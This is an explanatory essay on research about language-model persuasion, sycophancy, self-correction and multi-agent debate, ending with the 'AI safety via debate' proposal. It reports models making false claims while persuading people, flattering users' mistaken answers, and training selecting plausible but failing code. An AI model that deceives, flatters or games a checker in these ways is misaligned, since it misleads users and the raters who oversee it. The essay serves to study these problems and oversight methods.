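The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that more false claims helped once they controlled for the total number of claims. The evidence suggests that rewarding persuasion can make a model less accurate even if no one rewards falsehood.

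### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which topics to argue, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models also beat ordinary survey participants by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

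The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the model still led by 4.1 points.

That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the model to human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under those limits, the model made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

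In a further experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. After five to ten months, the models' effect on political views had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

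These results show that models can persuade, but not that approval training taught them to. The researchers told the models to persuade, gave them the most effective known strategy, and didn't compare models before and after approval training. If a model only matches a good debater at equal speed, its lead comes from writing quickly and knowing a lot, both of which it could have gained without human approval.

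*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model can persuade people without much insight into them. OpenAI's model o3 had to get a listener to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. In one experiment, the listener was a simple program that changed its choice only when the new facts made another policy better by its own standards. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to ask, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. Yet with human listeners, o3 did better than human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the listener knew and valued.

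### What the listeners could check

Mercier and Sperber would expect people to respond to reasons, and in these experiments they did. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in their own small sample, where GPT-5 tried to persuade people, and in a larger set of conversations from an earlier study. About half of their own participants barely changed their minds, while the others shifted a lot early in the conversation and then moved partway back.

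However, the listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

This fits the theory better than it may seem to. Nina can check Omar's argument about the ball because it starts from prices she already accepts, but she has to trust a statistic about hospital waiting times or look it up. Through epistemic vigilance, she can judge whether the statistic fits with her beliefs and supports the conclusion, but not whether someone invented it. When a model makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, she doesn't have time to check the premises of its arguments.

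Human speakers can exploit this too, but they know fewer facts, type more slowly, and may lose their reputation if someone catches them inventing things. A rater who judges an unfamiliar topic in a few minutes is in much the same position as these participants, so she too may approve of a detailed argument without knowing whether it is accurate.

Some developers replace human raters with models, which can compare answers much faster. But models may not respond to arguments as people do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues had models play people listening to a persuader, and had another model rate how human the listeners seemed. The simulated listeners scored about 64 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants. A model trained on the approval of such a listener might learn persuasion that works poorly on people, or miss mistakes that people would notice.

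### When persuasion favours the truth

A model can be persuasive without making false claims. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 led people to give up conspiracy beliefs. The model answered each person's arguments with detailed counterarguments. According to Moore, Goodman and colleagues, such effects can last for weeks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which models influenced voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

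These findings count against the view that people ignore evidence on subjects they care about. They also suggest that interactive argument, which Mercier and Sperber recommend, has an advantage. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* raises another possible explanation for the conspiracy result: people may not have the same prejudices about a machine as about a human opponent. Someone who would lose face by giving in to a relative might find it easier to give in to a chatbot.

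But the researchers had chosen the truth as the side to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite other work in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The truth may have an advantage, since there is usually more real evidence for it, but a model that can invent evidence doesn't need real evidence. A reward for persuading doesn't depend on which side the model takes or how accurate it is, though both determine whether its persuasion improves people's beliefs.

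If a program checks the answers and accepts every right one and no wrong ones, then a is 1 and b is 0. Approval then equals q, the share of answers that are right, so the model can earn more reward only by being right more often. Chuma and colleagues call the selection of models tuned to human preferences "approval-shaped" and the selection of systems such as AlphaProof "verifier-shaped". In AlphaProof, a learned network proposes mathematical proofs and an exact checker accepts or rejects them.

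Most checkers are less exact. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues used one that ran only two simple tests, so it accepted programs that failed harder ones. Its b was above zero even though flattery and time pressure could not affect it. Training against a weak test can therefore select for plausible failures, much as training against a hurried rater does.

### The opponent who isn't there

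In Mercier and Sperber's account, argument works because each person defends her own view to someone who doubts it. A model trained on human approval often argues for its listener's view instead. If Nina tells it that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, which is wrong, and training has made it sycophantic on such questions, it will give one-sided reasons for her answer, as an advocate would.

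In one way this makes the strong claim about language models less worrying, because sycophancy doesn't change anyone's mind. Evidence that models flatter users is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to persuade them. Flattery and persuasion can both raise b, and which works better may depend on whether the user has revealed an opinion. If she has, the model can agree with her, but otherwise it has to make its answer look right.

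It is worse in another way, because a sycophantic model is more like the friend who also thought of 10 cents than like Omar. The friend's agreement would only make Nina more confident, and the model can argue for her mistake better than she can. She probably won't examine its reasons closely either, because she already accepts the conclusion.

How much a model's agreement misleads a user depends on how often she thinks it agrees with people who are wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is right, and the model agrees with 95 per cent of users who are right and 60 per cent of those who are wrong. By Bayes's rule, its agreement multiplies her odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and should raise her confidence to only 61 per cent. If she treats the model as an independent second opinion and assumes it agrees with just 10 per cent of users who are wrong, she will become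 about 90 per cent confident.

The lack of an opponent also affects training. A listener can object to a weak argument and make the speaker respond, but a rater's objections usually reach the model only as a preference for one finished answer over another.

However, users do sometimes have an opponent. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward favoured correcting the user on most questions. A model may also keep its own answer, particularly when the user has no view. People can also ask a chatbot to argue against their opinion, though the theory suggests they will seldom think to do so when they feel sure.

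### Models that argue back

To remove the reward for agreeing, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score when a model endorses a user's false belief. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested this version in practice. Applying the penalty also requires detecting agreement and identifying false beliefs, which are hardest to identify on the questions where users most need correcting.

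*Toward Reasonable Parrots* argues that models should go further and deliberately challenge users. Its example is a child who asks ChatGPT how to convince her parents to buy her a new smartphone. ChatGPT suggests a strategy without asking how old she is or why she wants the phone. Several models were then told to play four parrots. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts her arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies.

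When the child said that all her friends had new phones, the parrots asked whether she needed one or only wanted to fit in. But they also told her which reasons her parents might find more convincing, such as how a new phone could help with her education. The objections improved her case, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but they didn't necessarily bring her closer to a sensible decision.

These are sample conversations, and the designers don't report a trial with users. They cite research by Ma and colleagues (2025), in which an assistant that followed principles of deliberation helped people make more accurate decisions about graduate admissions. They also cite evidence that models have trouble accepting a valid counterargument without abandoning their whole position. If a model gives way as soon as the user pushes back, it will soon stop providing the opposition that was missing.

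Constant opposition is no better a guide to the truth than constant agreement. A model that objects to every answer will object to 5 cents as readily as to 10, so Nina can't tell from the objection alone whether her answer is right. She has to judge the reasons given. People in the persuasion experiments easily accepted false claims, so a fluent challenger could also talk her out of a right answer. Questions carry less of this risk than a stream of facts. For example, the question "What would the bat cost if the ball cost 10 cents?" lets Nina work out the rest without trusting the model.

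Training on human approval could undo such a design. If users prefer to hear that they are right, their ratings will gradually favour models that challenge them less. A developer could ask raters to reward useful objections, but a rater who shares Nina's mistake may not recognise one. An alternative is debate, in which a second model argues against the first and has no incentive to agree with it or with Nina.

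## Do models argue and evaluate in the way the theory predicts?

A second model helps only if models respond sensibly to arguments. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people argue one-sidedly for their own views, judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own, and gain from discussion when they disagree. Researchers have tested models on something close to each prediction, though mostly not to test the theory.

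### Which side is a model's own?

In the bat-and-ball problem, Nina's side is the answer she believes, 10 cents. A model's side could be the answer it has just given, the user's view, or a position it takes regardless of how the question is worded.

To interpret a model's one-sided argument, a researcher has to know what the model's view was beforehand. Suppose a model that nearly always answers 5 cents happens to write 10 this time, and the user believes the answer is 15. If the model then argues for 10, it is defending its last answer. If it argues for 15, it is being sycophantic, and if it argues for 5, it has returned to its stable view.

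Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured this first. They put 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking each question five times. They took each model's most common answer as its view, and then reworded the question. They kept only the 145 questions on which every model was consistent.

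Next they told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, and let it choose which side to argue. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model. For example, if a model put duty above retribution, the judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the judge's side. When the researchers left out the description, the models rarely departed from the views the researchers had measured earlier.

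The models' positions were therefore fairly stable, but they changed easily when the task was to persuade a judge who disagreed. A person with myside bias would probably look for reasons that might change the judge's mind. But a person who only wanted to win might also pick the side the judge already favored.

### Arguing for a favoured position

Carro and colleagues then had the models debate one another, arguing both sides of each question. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, this time without an assigned character. All four debaters did better when the side they argued matched their own measured view, both against an opponent and when they argued to the judge alone.

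One explanation is that models argue better for what they believe, and another is that the judge, Haiku, believed the same things. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, Haiku picked the same side of a given question in 84.5 per cent of its judgements on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's own beliefs strongly influenced its judgements. Suppose two debaters share a view on every question, and the judge ignores their arguments but shares that view on 80 per cent of the questions. The debater arguing for the shared view will win 80 per cent of the time without arguing any better than its opponent.

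A further comparison makes the first explanation less likely. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for the model's view and one against it. It generally rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and more criticism of the other side. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people effort and can make their stories more elaborate, but they doubt how far this applies to models. The models may also have learned the pattern from human text. People who defend an unpopular view expect objections, so they may support it more thoroughly than they would a popular one.

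These experiments don't directly test for myside bias, which concerns the reasons people look for when nobody tells them which side to take. The debaters gave one-sided arguments because they were told to persuade. A closer test would be to let a model answer a question, ask it for any considerations that bear on the answer, and count how many support each side.

### Mistakes in a model's own words

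*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct mistakes in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already starts by saying the answer is 3, as if the model had written it. The mistake is the same in both conditions, so if a model corrects the user but not itself, the cause can't be a lack of arithmetic ability.

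Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one and 1,761 longer mathematical solutions with a mistake in them. For each model, he calculated

blind spot = 1 − (share of its own mistakes it recovers from ÷ share of the user's mistakes it recovers from).

If a model reaches the right answer after 80 per cent of the user's mistakes but only 20 per cent of its own, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models that don't write a chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

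Although this looks like selective laziness, Tsui attributes it to the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. He counted words in them such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, and in several well-known collections the typical example contained none. People who write or rate such examples prefer polished answers, so few examples contain a mistake followed by a correction. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent.

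An even simpler change, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. This fits the idea that models defend their answers by imitation, with no wish to save face.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, handled its own mistakes slightly better than the user's on two of the three sets of questions. Later training can evidently remove most of the blind spot, whatever its cause.

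Tsui acknowledges that the planted mistakes also exaggerate the problem, because the models hadn't made them. He therefore collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have been unable to catch many of the others, no matter who had made them.

Every item in these tests contains a mistake, so a model that objected to everything a user said would score highly. Tsui's design also changes the task along with the source of the mistake. The model has to answer a finished message when the mistake is the user's, but continue a reply when the mistake is its own. Tsui therefore says that his results concern roles in the conversation rather than authorship.

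*Cross-Context Review* (2026) puts this distinction to practical use by proposing that a model review its work in a new session, where the work no longer appears as its own output. It cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

### What persuades another model

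If models judge other speakers' arguments strictly, good arguments should persuade them more often than bad ones. In *Reasoning or Rambling*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another to change its answer. On factual questions, they counted only cases where the second model had started with the right answer, so every successful attempt made it give up a correct answer.

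Some persuaders were reasoning models, and the researchers could send the listener the persuader's chain of thought along with its message. They also replaced the chain of thought with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original.

| Sent with the message | Share of listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
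| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless text made the message almost as persuasive as a chain of thought did, and repeating the conclusion worked even better. In people, by contrast, Trouche and colleagues found that only one in 26 accepted an argument that no longer proved anything. Content still affected the models, because a different model's chain of thought made the message less persuasive than sending nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that flawed or contradictory reasoning reduces persuasiveness.

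They also measured how much attention a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to different parts of a message. In the final layer, each token of the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. When they hid the key words of the conclusion, the message no longer persuaded the model. This last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, since hiding those words may also hide the answer the model was supposed to adopt.

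Listeners did better when they wrote their own chain of thought. On factual questions, this cut the share persuaded by 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its message and by 10.4 points when it also sent its chain of thought. Telling listeners to check the logic and evidence in what they read also helped. However, these tests used only wrong arguments against right answers, so a listener that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues warn that their instruction might also block useful corrections. A test of epistemic vigilance would have to include good arguments as well.

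### Following the other speaker

Models often adopt another model's answer when they learn that it disagrees with theirs. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how often each model switched to the other's answer ("conformity") and how often it repeated its own ("obstinacy") when two copies of the same model disagreed. Conformity was higher in most tests. This is the reverse of selective laziness, since the human participants tended to keep their own answers.

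Some of this could be reasonable, because a model that was never sure of its answer ought to reconsider. To separate that from deference, Choi and colleagues describe a model's belief as a number of points for each answer. Reading an answer adds points to it, and the number may depend on whose answer it is. This gives

conformity − obstinacy = [(points for the peer's answer − points for its own) + (weight of the peer − weight of itself)] ÷ total points after reading.

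Suppose a model has 6 points for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 1 for everything else. If both speakers have a weight of 1, it repeats its own answer with a probability of 7 in 12 and adopts the peer's with a probability of 4 in 12. If the peer has a weight of 4, both probabilities become 7 in 15, even though the model started with twice as much support for its own answer.

The researchers then removed the labels identifying each model's own answer. On a broad test of knowledge, the difference between conformity and obstinacy in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.608 to 0.024. Most of the model's deference had come from the labels rather than the content of the answers.

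Deference of this kind does surprisingly little damage among identical copies. Suppose one copy says the ball costs 5 cents, another says 10, and each adopts the other's answer. The number of right answers stays the same, but neither copy has learned anything, even though one started with the right answer and could have explained it.

### Discussion or voting

In 2023, Du and colleagues described an early form of discussion among several copies of one model. According to *Social Reasoning in Machines*, their method produced fewer factual and logical mistakes than a single model answering alone. They also warned that models can reinforce a shared mistake if they can't spot what is wrong with it.

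A group of models has an advantage over a single model even if its members never communicate. Suppose five models each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another. At least three will be right 68 per cent of the time, so a majority vote adds eight percentage points without any discussion. To show that discussion helps, researchers have to compare the results after discussion with a vote on the models' first answers.

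*Debate or Vote* (2025) makes this comparison and attributes most of the gain to voting. Its mathematical argument resembles drawing balls from a bag. Suppose a model's belief is a bag with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. It hears an answer from a peer with the same belief, and adds a ball for that answer. There is a 60 per cent chance that its share of right balls rises to 7 in 11, and a 40 per cent chance that it falls to 6 in 11. The average is

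0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

When a model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the peers it hears from, that belief can rise or fall but on average stays the same. Mathematicians call this a martingale. Real models in the paper's experiments showed nearly the same flat pattern.

But the models in this argument only count answers. Omar would add one ball to Nina's bag whether he explained why the answer is 5 cents or only guessed it. The argument therefore shows that discussion is useless among listeners who don't evaluate reasons, which Mercier and Sperber could readily accept. But real models behaved much like these imaginary ones, and that counts against applying the theory to language models.

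In one of the card experiments, 20 per cent of people could solve the task alone, but 63 per cent of groups solved it. At that individual rate, a majority vote in a group of five would give the right answer only about 6 per cent of the time. Researchers could look for the same effect in models by choosing questions that most of the group gets wrong, so that a good argument and a majority vote lead to different answers.

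Discussion might still help models under other conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale argument with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that discussion can beat a majority vote under certain assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) suggests starting with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct, or having models state how confident they are. Stating confidence helps only if models tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models for discussion, so that their private judgments of each other's answers tend towards the truth. This comes closest to what the theory requires, because it tries to improve how models evaluate arguments.

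### A direct test of the theory

Tom Pecher's master's dissertation, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (University of Bath, submitted May 2026), sets out to test Mercier and Sperber's theory on models. Pecher argues that earlier discussions between models gave poor results because they used identical models and encouraged them to cooperate, whereas the theory calls for disagreement and criticism.

Pecher's main experiment used four models, with between 3 and 675 billion parameters. They answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model then criticised every other model's answer, with instructions to point out mistakes, and revised its own answer after reading the others' criticism. They did this for four rounds, and he repeated the experiment three times.

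The models' scores generally rose and moved closer together. To find out why, Pecher removed parts of the procedure.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sham criticism | Critics wrote about an unrelated subject | Larger models hardly changed, smaller ones got worse |
| Solo revision | Each model revised its answer without criticism | Scores stayed nearly constant |
| No revision | Models had to ignore the criticism and repeat their answers | Scores stayed constant, except that one model improved |
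| Identical models | Four copies of one model, in three separate groups | No gain, and some decline |

The first two results show that the models needed criticism about the question to improve, not just more text to read or another chance to answer.

Pecher also tested a group of five copies of GPT-4o-mini that differed in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At the highest temperature, the answers became gibberish. Some of the more random copies improved, but they also improved when they revised alone, probably because they were recovering from garbled output. He concludes that varying the temperature is a poor way to create real differences of opinion.

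He regards the failure of identical models as his strongest evidence, because the theory predicts that discussion needs disagreement. But unlike the identical groups, his mixed group contained stronger and weaker models, so a weak one could improve by copying a strong one. In another of his experiments, four different small models discussed 50 questions and tended to get worse, while groups of different medium-sized or large models improved overall. Variety alone is evidently not enough, and the models may also have to be good enough to recognise a sound criticism.

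The same doubt applies to Pecher's proposed ranking method, in which a fixed panel of eight models criticises the model under test. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose from 50.7 to 78.3 per cent after three rounds, while the 27-billion version rose only from 72.3 to 74.0. Pecher takes this as a sign that the smaller model is better at correcting itself. The smaller model could also be more likely to follow advice, which would often have been right because the panel included much larger models.

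None of the dissertation's experiments compares discussion with a vote on the first answers. Pecher notes that he had too few repetitions for formal significance tests and calls his results suggestive. His broader conclusion, that argument is a universally better way to reason and not a quirk of human evolution, goes well beyond these results. A benefit from argument in models trained on human text can't show whether minds that had never encountered such text would benefit too.

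### Ten questions coded by hand

Pecher looked more closely at how criticism works in two of his experiments. He picked ten of the 100 questions at random and read what the models had written about them. One question asked when you should watch out for vampires. A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model first chose the full moon. One critic backed the correct answer, that vampires aren't real. Another said that night fitted the folklore better but that only the correct answer was factual, and the last called the correct answer misleading. Nemotron switched to the correct answer even though the critics disagreed, so it did more than accept whatever it read.

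In other cases, a model that had been right adopted the majority's wrong answer. As Mercier and Sperber would expect, the models also made no progress on the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in *Snow White*, because none of them could give a reason for one version over another. A few times, one model convinced the rest that another member of the group was a different model, although the record clearly showed which model it was.

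Pecher then counted how often valid criticism came before a right answer. He called criticism valid if it supported the correct option, even if its reasoning was unsound. His table gives each combination as a share of the total across four models, ten questions and four rounds.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid criticism | 0.513 | 0.060 | 0.573 |
| Invalid criticism | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.427 |

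Pecher works out how much of the criticism before right answers was valid. The rate of right answers after each kind of criticism is more informative. Models answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time after valid criticism (0.513 ÷ 0.573) and about 53 per cent of the time after invalid criticism (0.225 ÷ 0.427).

Easy questions could also produce this gap, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that models respond to valid criticism. Nearly every model can correctly say where Barack Obama was born, so the critics will support the right answer and the model will give it, but not because of what the critics wrote.

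Suppose five of the ten questions are easy and five are hard. On the easy ones, 95 per cent of the criticism is valid and the models are always right. On the hard ones, 20 per cent of the criticism is valid and the models are right half the time. Suppose also that criticism has no effect on the models' answers. The shares would then be as follows.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
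| Valid criticism | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.575 |
| Invalid criticism | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.425 |

Criticism has no effect on the models, yet they are right 91 per cent of the time after valid criticism and 53 per cent after invalid criticism, almost exactly as in Pecher's table. His data therefore can't rule out the possibility that criticism has no effect. A better measure would take models that had just given the same wrong answer to the same question, and compare how many changed to the right answer after valid criticism with how many did so after invalid criticism.

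Pecher's other count compares discussion with solo revision on the same ten questions. He reports 18 more correct answers with discussion, but the entries in his table add up to 16, and two of those come from first answers, given before any criticism. The largest model gave fewer correct answers with discussion. He sees the overall increase as a sign that models evaluate other models' arguments better than they produce their own.

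The comparison can't show that models judge others' arguments more carefully than their own, because the models in the discussion had new information. Each had read three criticisms, sometimes from a stronger model, while a model revising alone had only its own earlier answer. People would also do better after reading three other opinions, even if they were equally careful with their own arguments and other people's. In the human study of selective laziness, by contrast, only the supposed author of the argument changed.

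### Testing models for selective laziness

Researchers could run the human experiment on models more cleanly than on people.

1. A model answers a set of questions with known answers and writes an argument for each answer. The questions should be hard enough that it gets many of them wrong.

2. In a new conversation, the researchers show the model one of these arguments, describe it as the model's own earlier work, and ask whether to accept it. In another new conversation, they show the same argument and attribute it to a different model.

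3. They repeat this for right and wrong answers, and calculate the share of wrong arguments the model rejects minus the share of right arguments it rejects.

The final figure measures how well the model tells good arguments from bad. In the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people who took their own argument for someone else's scored 26 points (69 per cent minus 43). When they reconsidered their answers while writing the arguments, they scored 4 points (17 per cent minus 13). A model with the same pattern should score higher when it treats the argument as another model's.

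If the model rejected more of both the right and the wrong arguments when they came from another model, it would be stricter but no better at telling them apart. If it accepted more of both, it would be deferring to the other model, as most of the models did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

Tsui ran part of this experiment by showing models the same mistakes as their own words and as the user's, but he didn't include correct answers. Choi and colleagues kept the answers the same and removed the labels, but their measure doesn't distinguish following a right answer from following a wrong one. Combining the two designs would supply most of what is missing.

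Models would be easier to test than people in one respect, because a model in a new conversation has no memory of what it wrote, whereas about half of the human participants noticed that the researchers had swapped the answers. The model might still recognise its own style, since Carro and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models can identify and favour their own text. Another model could rewrite all the arguments in the same style to prevent this.

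The researchers could also leave some arguments in the conversation where the model wrote them. If the model missed mistakes there but caught them in a new conversation under the label "your earlier answer", the cause would be the text's position rather than its supposed author. And they could run the whole test on one model after each stage of its training. The blind spot Tsui found depended heavily on the fine-tuning examples, so a model's tendency to check its own arguments less carefully might also appear, or disappear, well after pretraining.

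## Why might a contest between two persuaders favour the truth?

When models discuss a question, one with the right answer will often give it up as soon as another disagrees. Debate discourages this because a model that gives in loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. They hoped that when two models compete to convince a judge, the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

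### The rules

1. Two debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains the other loses.

In an example from the 2018 paper, a judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

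The debaters never list everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. They follow one line of argument to its end, and the judge relies on each debater to pick the best reply available. If Alice had changed her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was still a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unnatural in a human conversation, where people learn from each other as they talk.

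The argument that debate favours the truth depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which the debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. The photograph shows a cat, but Bob says it is a dog. Alice says that a small patch is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green just above or below the patch. Bob has to invent something new for every detail Alice mentions, while she only has to describe what she sees. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

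In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false one. When researchers test debate, they usually assign a true answer to one debater and a false one to the other. If an honest debater beats every dishonest one, a debater free to choose its answer should learn to be honest.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues also support their claim with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program. Working alone, the judge can solve only problems that are quick to work out. With one adviser, it can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as large sudokus. With two opposing debaters who play perfectly, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that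 a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

Suppose Alice says there are 32 prime numbers up to 128, when there are 31. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 32, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. She then has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half |
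|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 18 + 14 | 18 + 13 |
| 65–128 | 7 + 7 | 6 + 7 |
| 65–96 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 81–96 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 89–96 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 89–92 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 91–92 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Alice now claims that 91 is prime. The judge has had to check only some additions and can settle the dispute by testing this one number, which is 7 × 13. If Alice had given the correct count, 31, Bob could not have found a half where her count was wrong. The method needs only 100 splits for the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a range too large for any computer to check number by number.

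The theorem assumes that the debaters can compute anything. Real models can't, so Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version for debaters with limited computing time. For problems that have such a protocol, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even if it can use only strategies that run within the limit.

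The judge in these proofs also never makes a mistake about the final step. A beginner can tell who won a game of Go between two experts by counting the score, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

### What the opponent cancels out

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers assign the consultant a true answer in some sessions and a false one in others, and the judge can question it before deciding. The researchers treat consultancy as a stand-in for approval training, where a rater hears from only one model.

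A small model shows what the opponent might contribute. Suppose the judge picks the true answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(E + Rt − Rf)).

E is the advantage that evidence gives the truth. Rt and Rf are the rhetorical strengths of the true and false sides, meaning how convincing their arguments are apart from the evidence. When E is 1, the truth wins 73 per cent of the time if Rt and Rf are equal, but only 38 per cent of the time if Rf is 1.5 higher than Rt.

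Consultancy has only one of the two rhetorical terms. The table shows how often the judge picks the truth as the persuaders become more skilful, with E held at 1.

| Rhetorical skill | Debate between equals | Consultant argues for the truth | Consultant argues for a falsehood | Consultancy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 27% | 61% |
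| 3 | 73% | 98% | 12% | 55% |

Skill that both debaters share cancels out. A consultant's skill doesn't, so the judge increasingly believes whatever the consultant says.

In the same model, training would reward honesty if the debaters could choose their answers. Assume that two equally skilled debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins 50 per cent of the time by telling the truth and 27 per cent by lying. Against a liar, it wins 73 per cent by telling the truth and 50 per cent by lying. Honesty therefore raises its win rate by 23 percentage points in both cases, however skilful the debaters become. A consultant that can choose its answer also does better by telling the truth, but the advantage shrinks from 46 points when it has no skill to 10 when its skill is 3. Debate rewards honesty as long as the truth wins more than half the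 time, even if the judge still makes mistakes.

But if lying brings an extra 1.5 in rhetoric, a liar beats an honest opponent 62 per cent of the time, and both debaters should learn to lie. In this model, lying is harder than refuting a lie only when the liar's rhetorical advantage is smaller than E. The rules don't guarantee that it will be, because a liar can invent a neat story when the truth may be complicated.

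E isn't fixed either, because a good opponent can increase it by finding evidence the judge would have missed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when the judge hasn't read a passage and the debaters can quote from it. E can also be negative, when a question is so misleading that the evidence seems to favour the wrong answer. Two equally skilled debaters may then leave the judge wrong most of the time.

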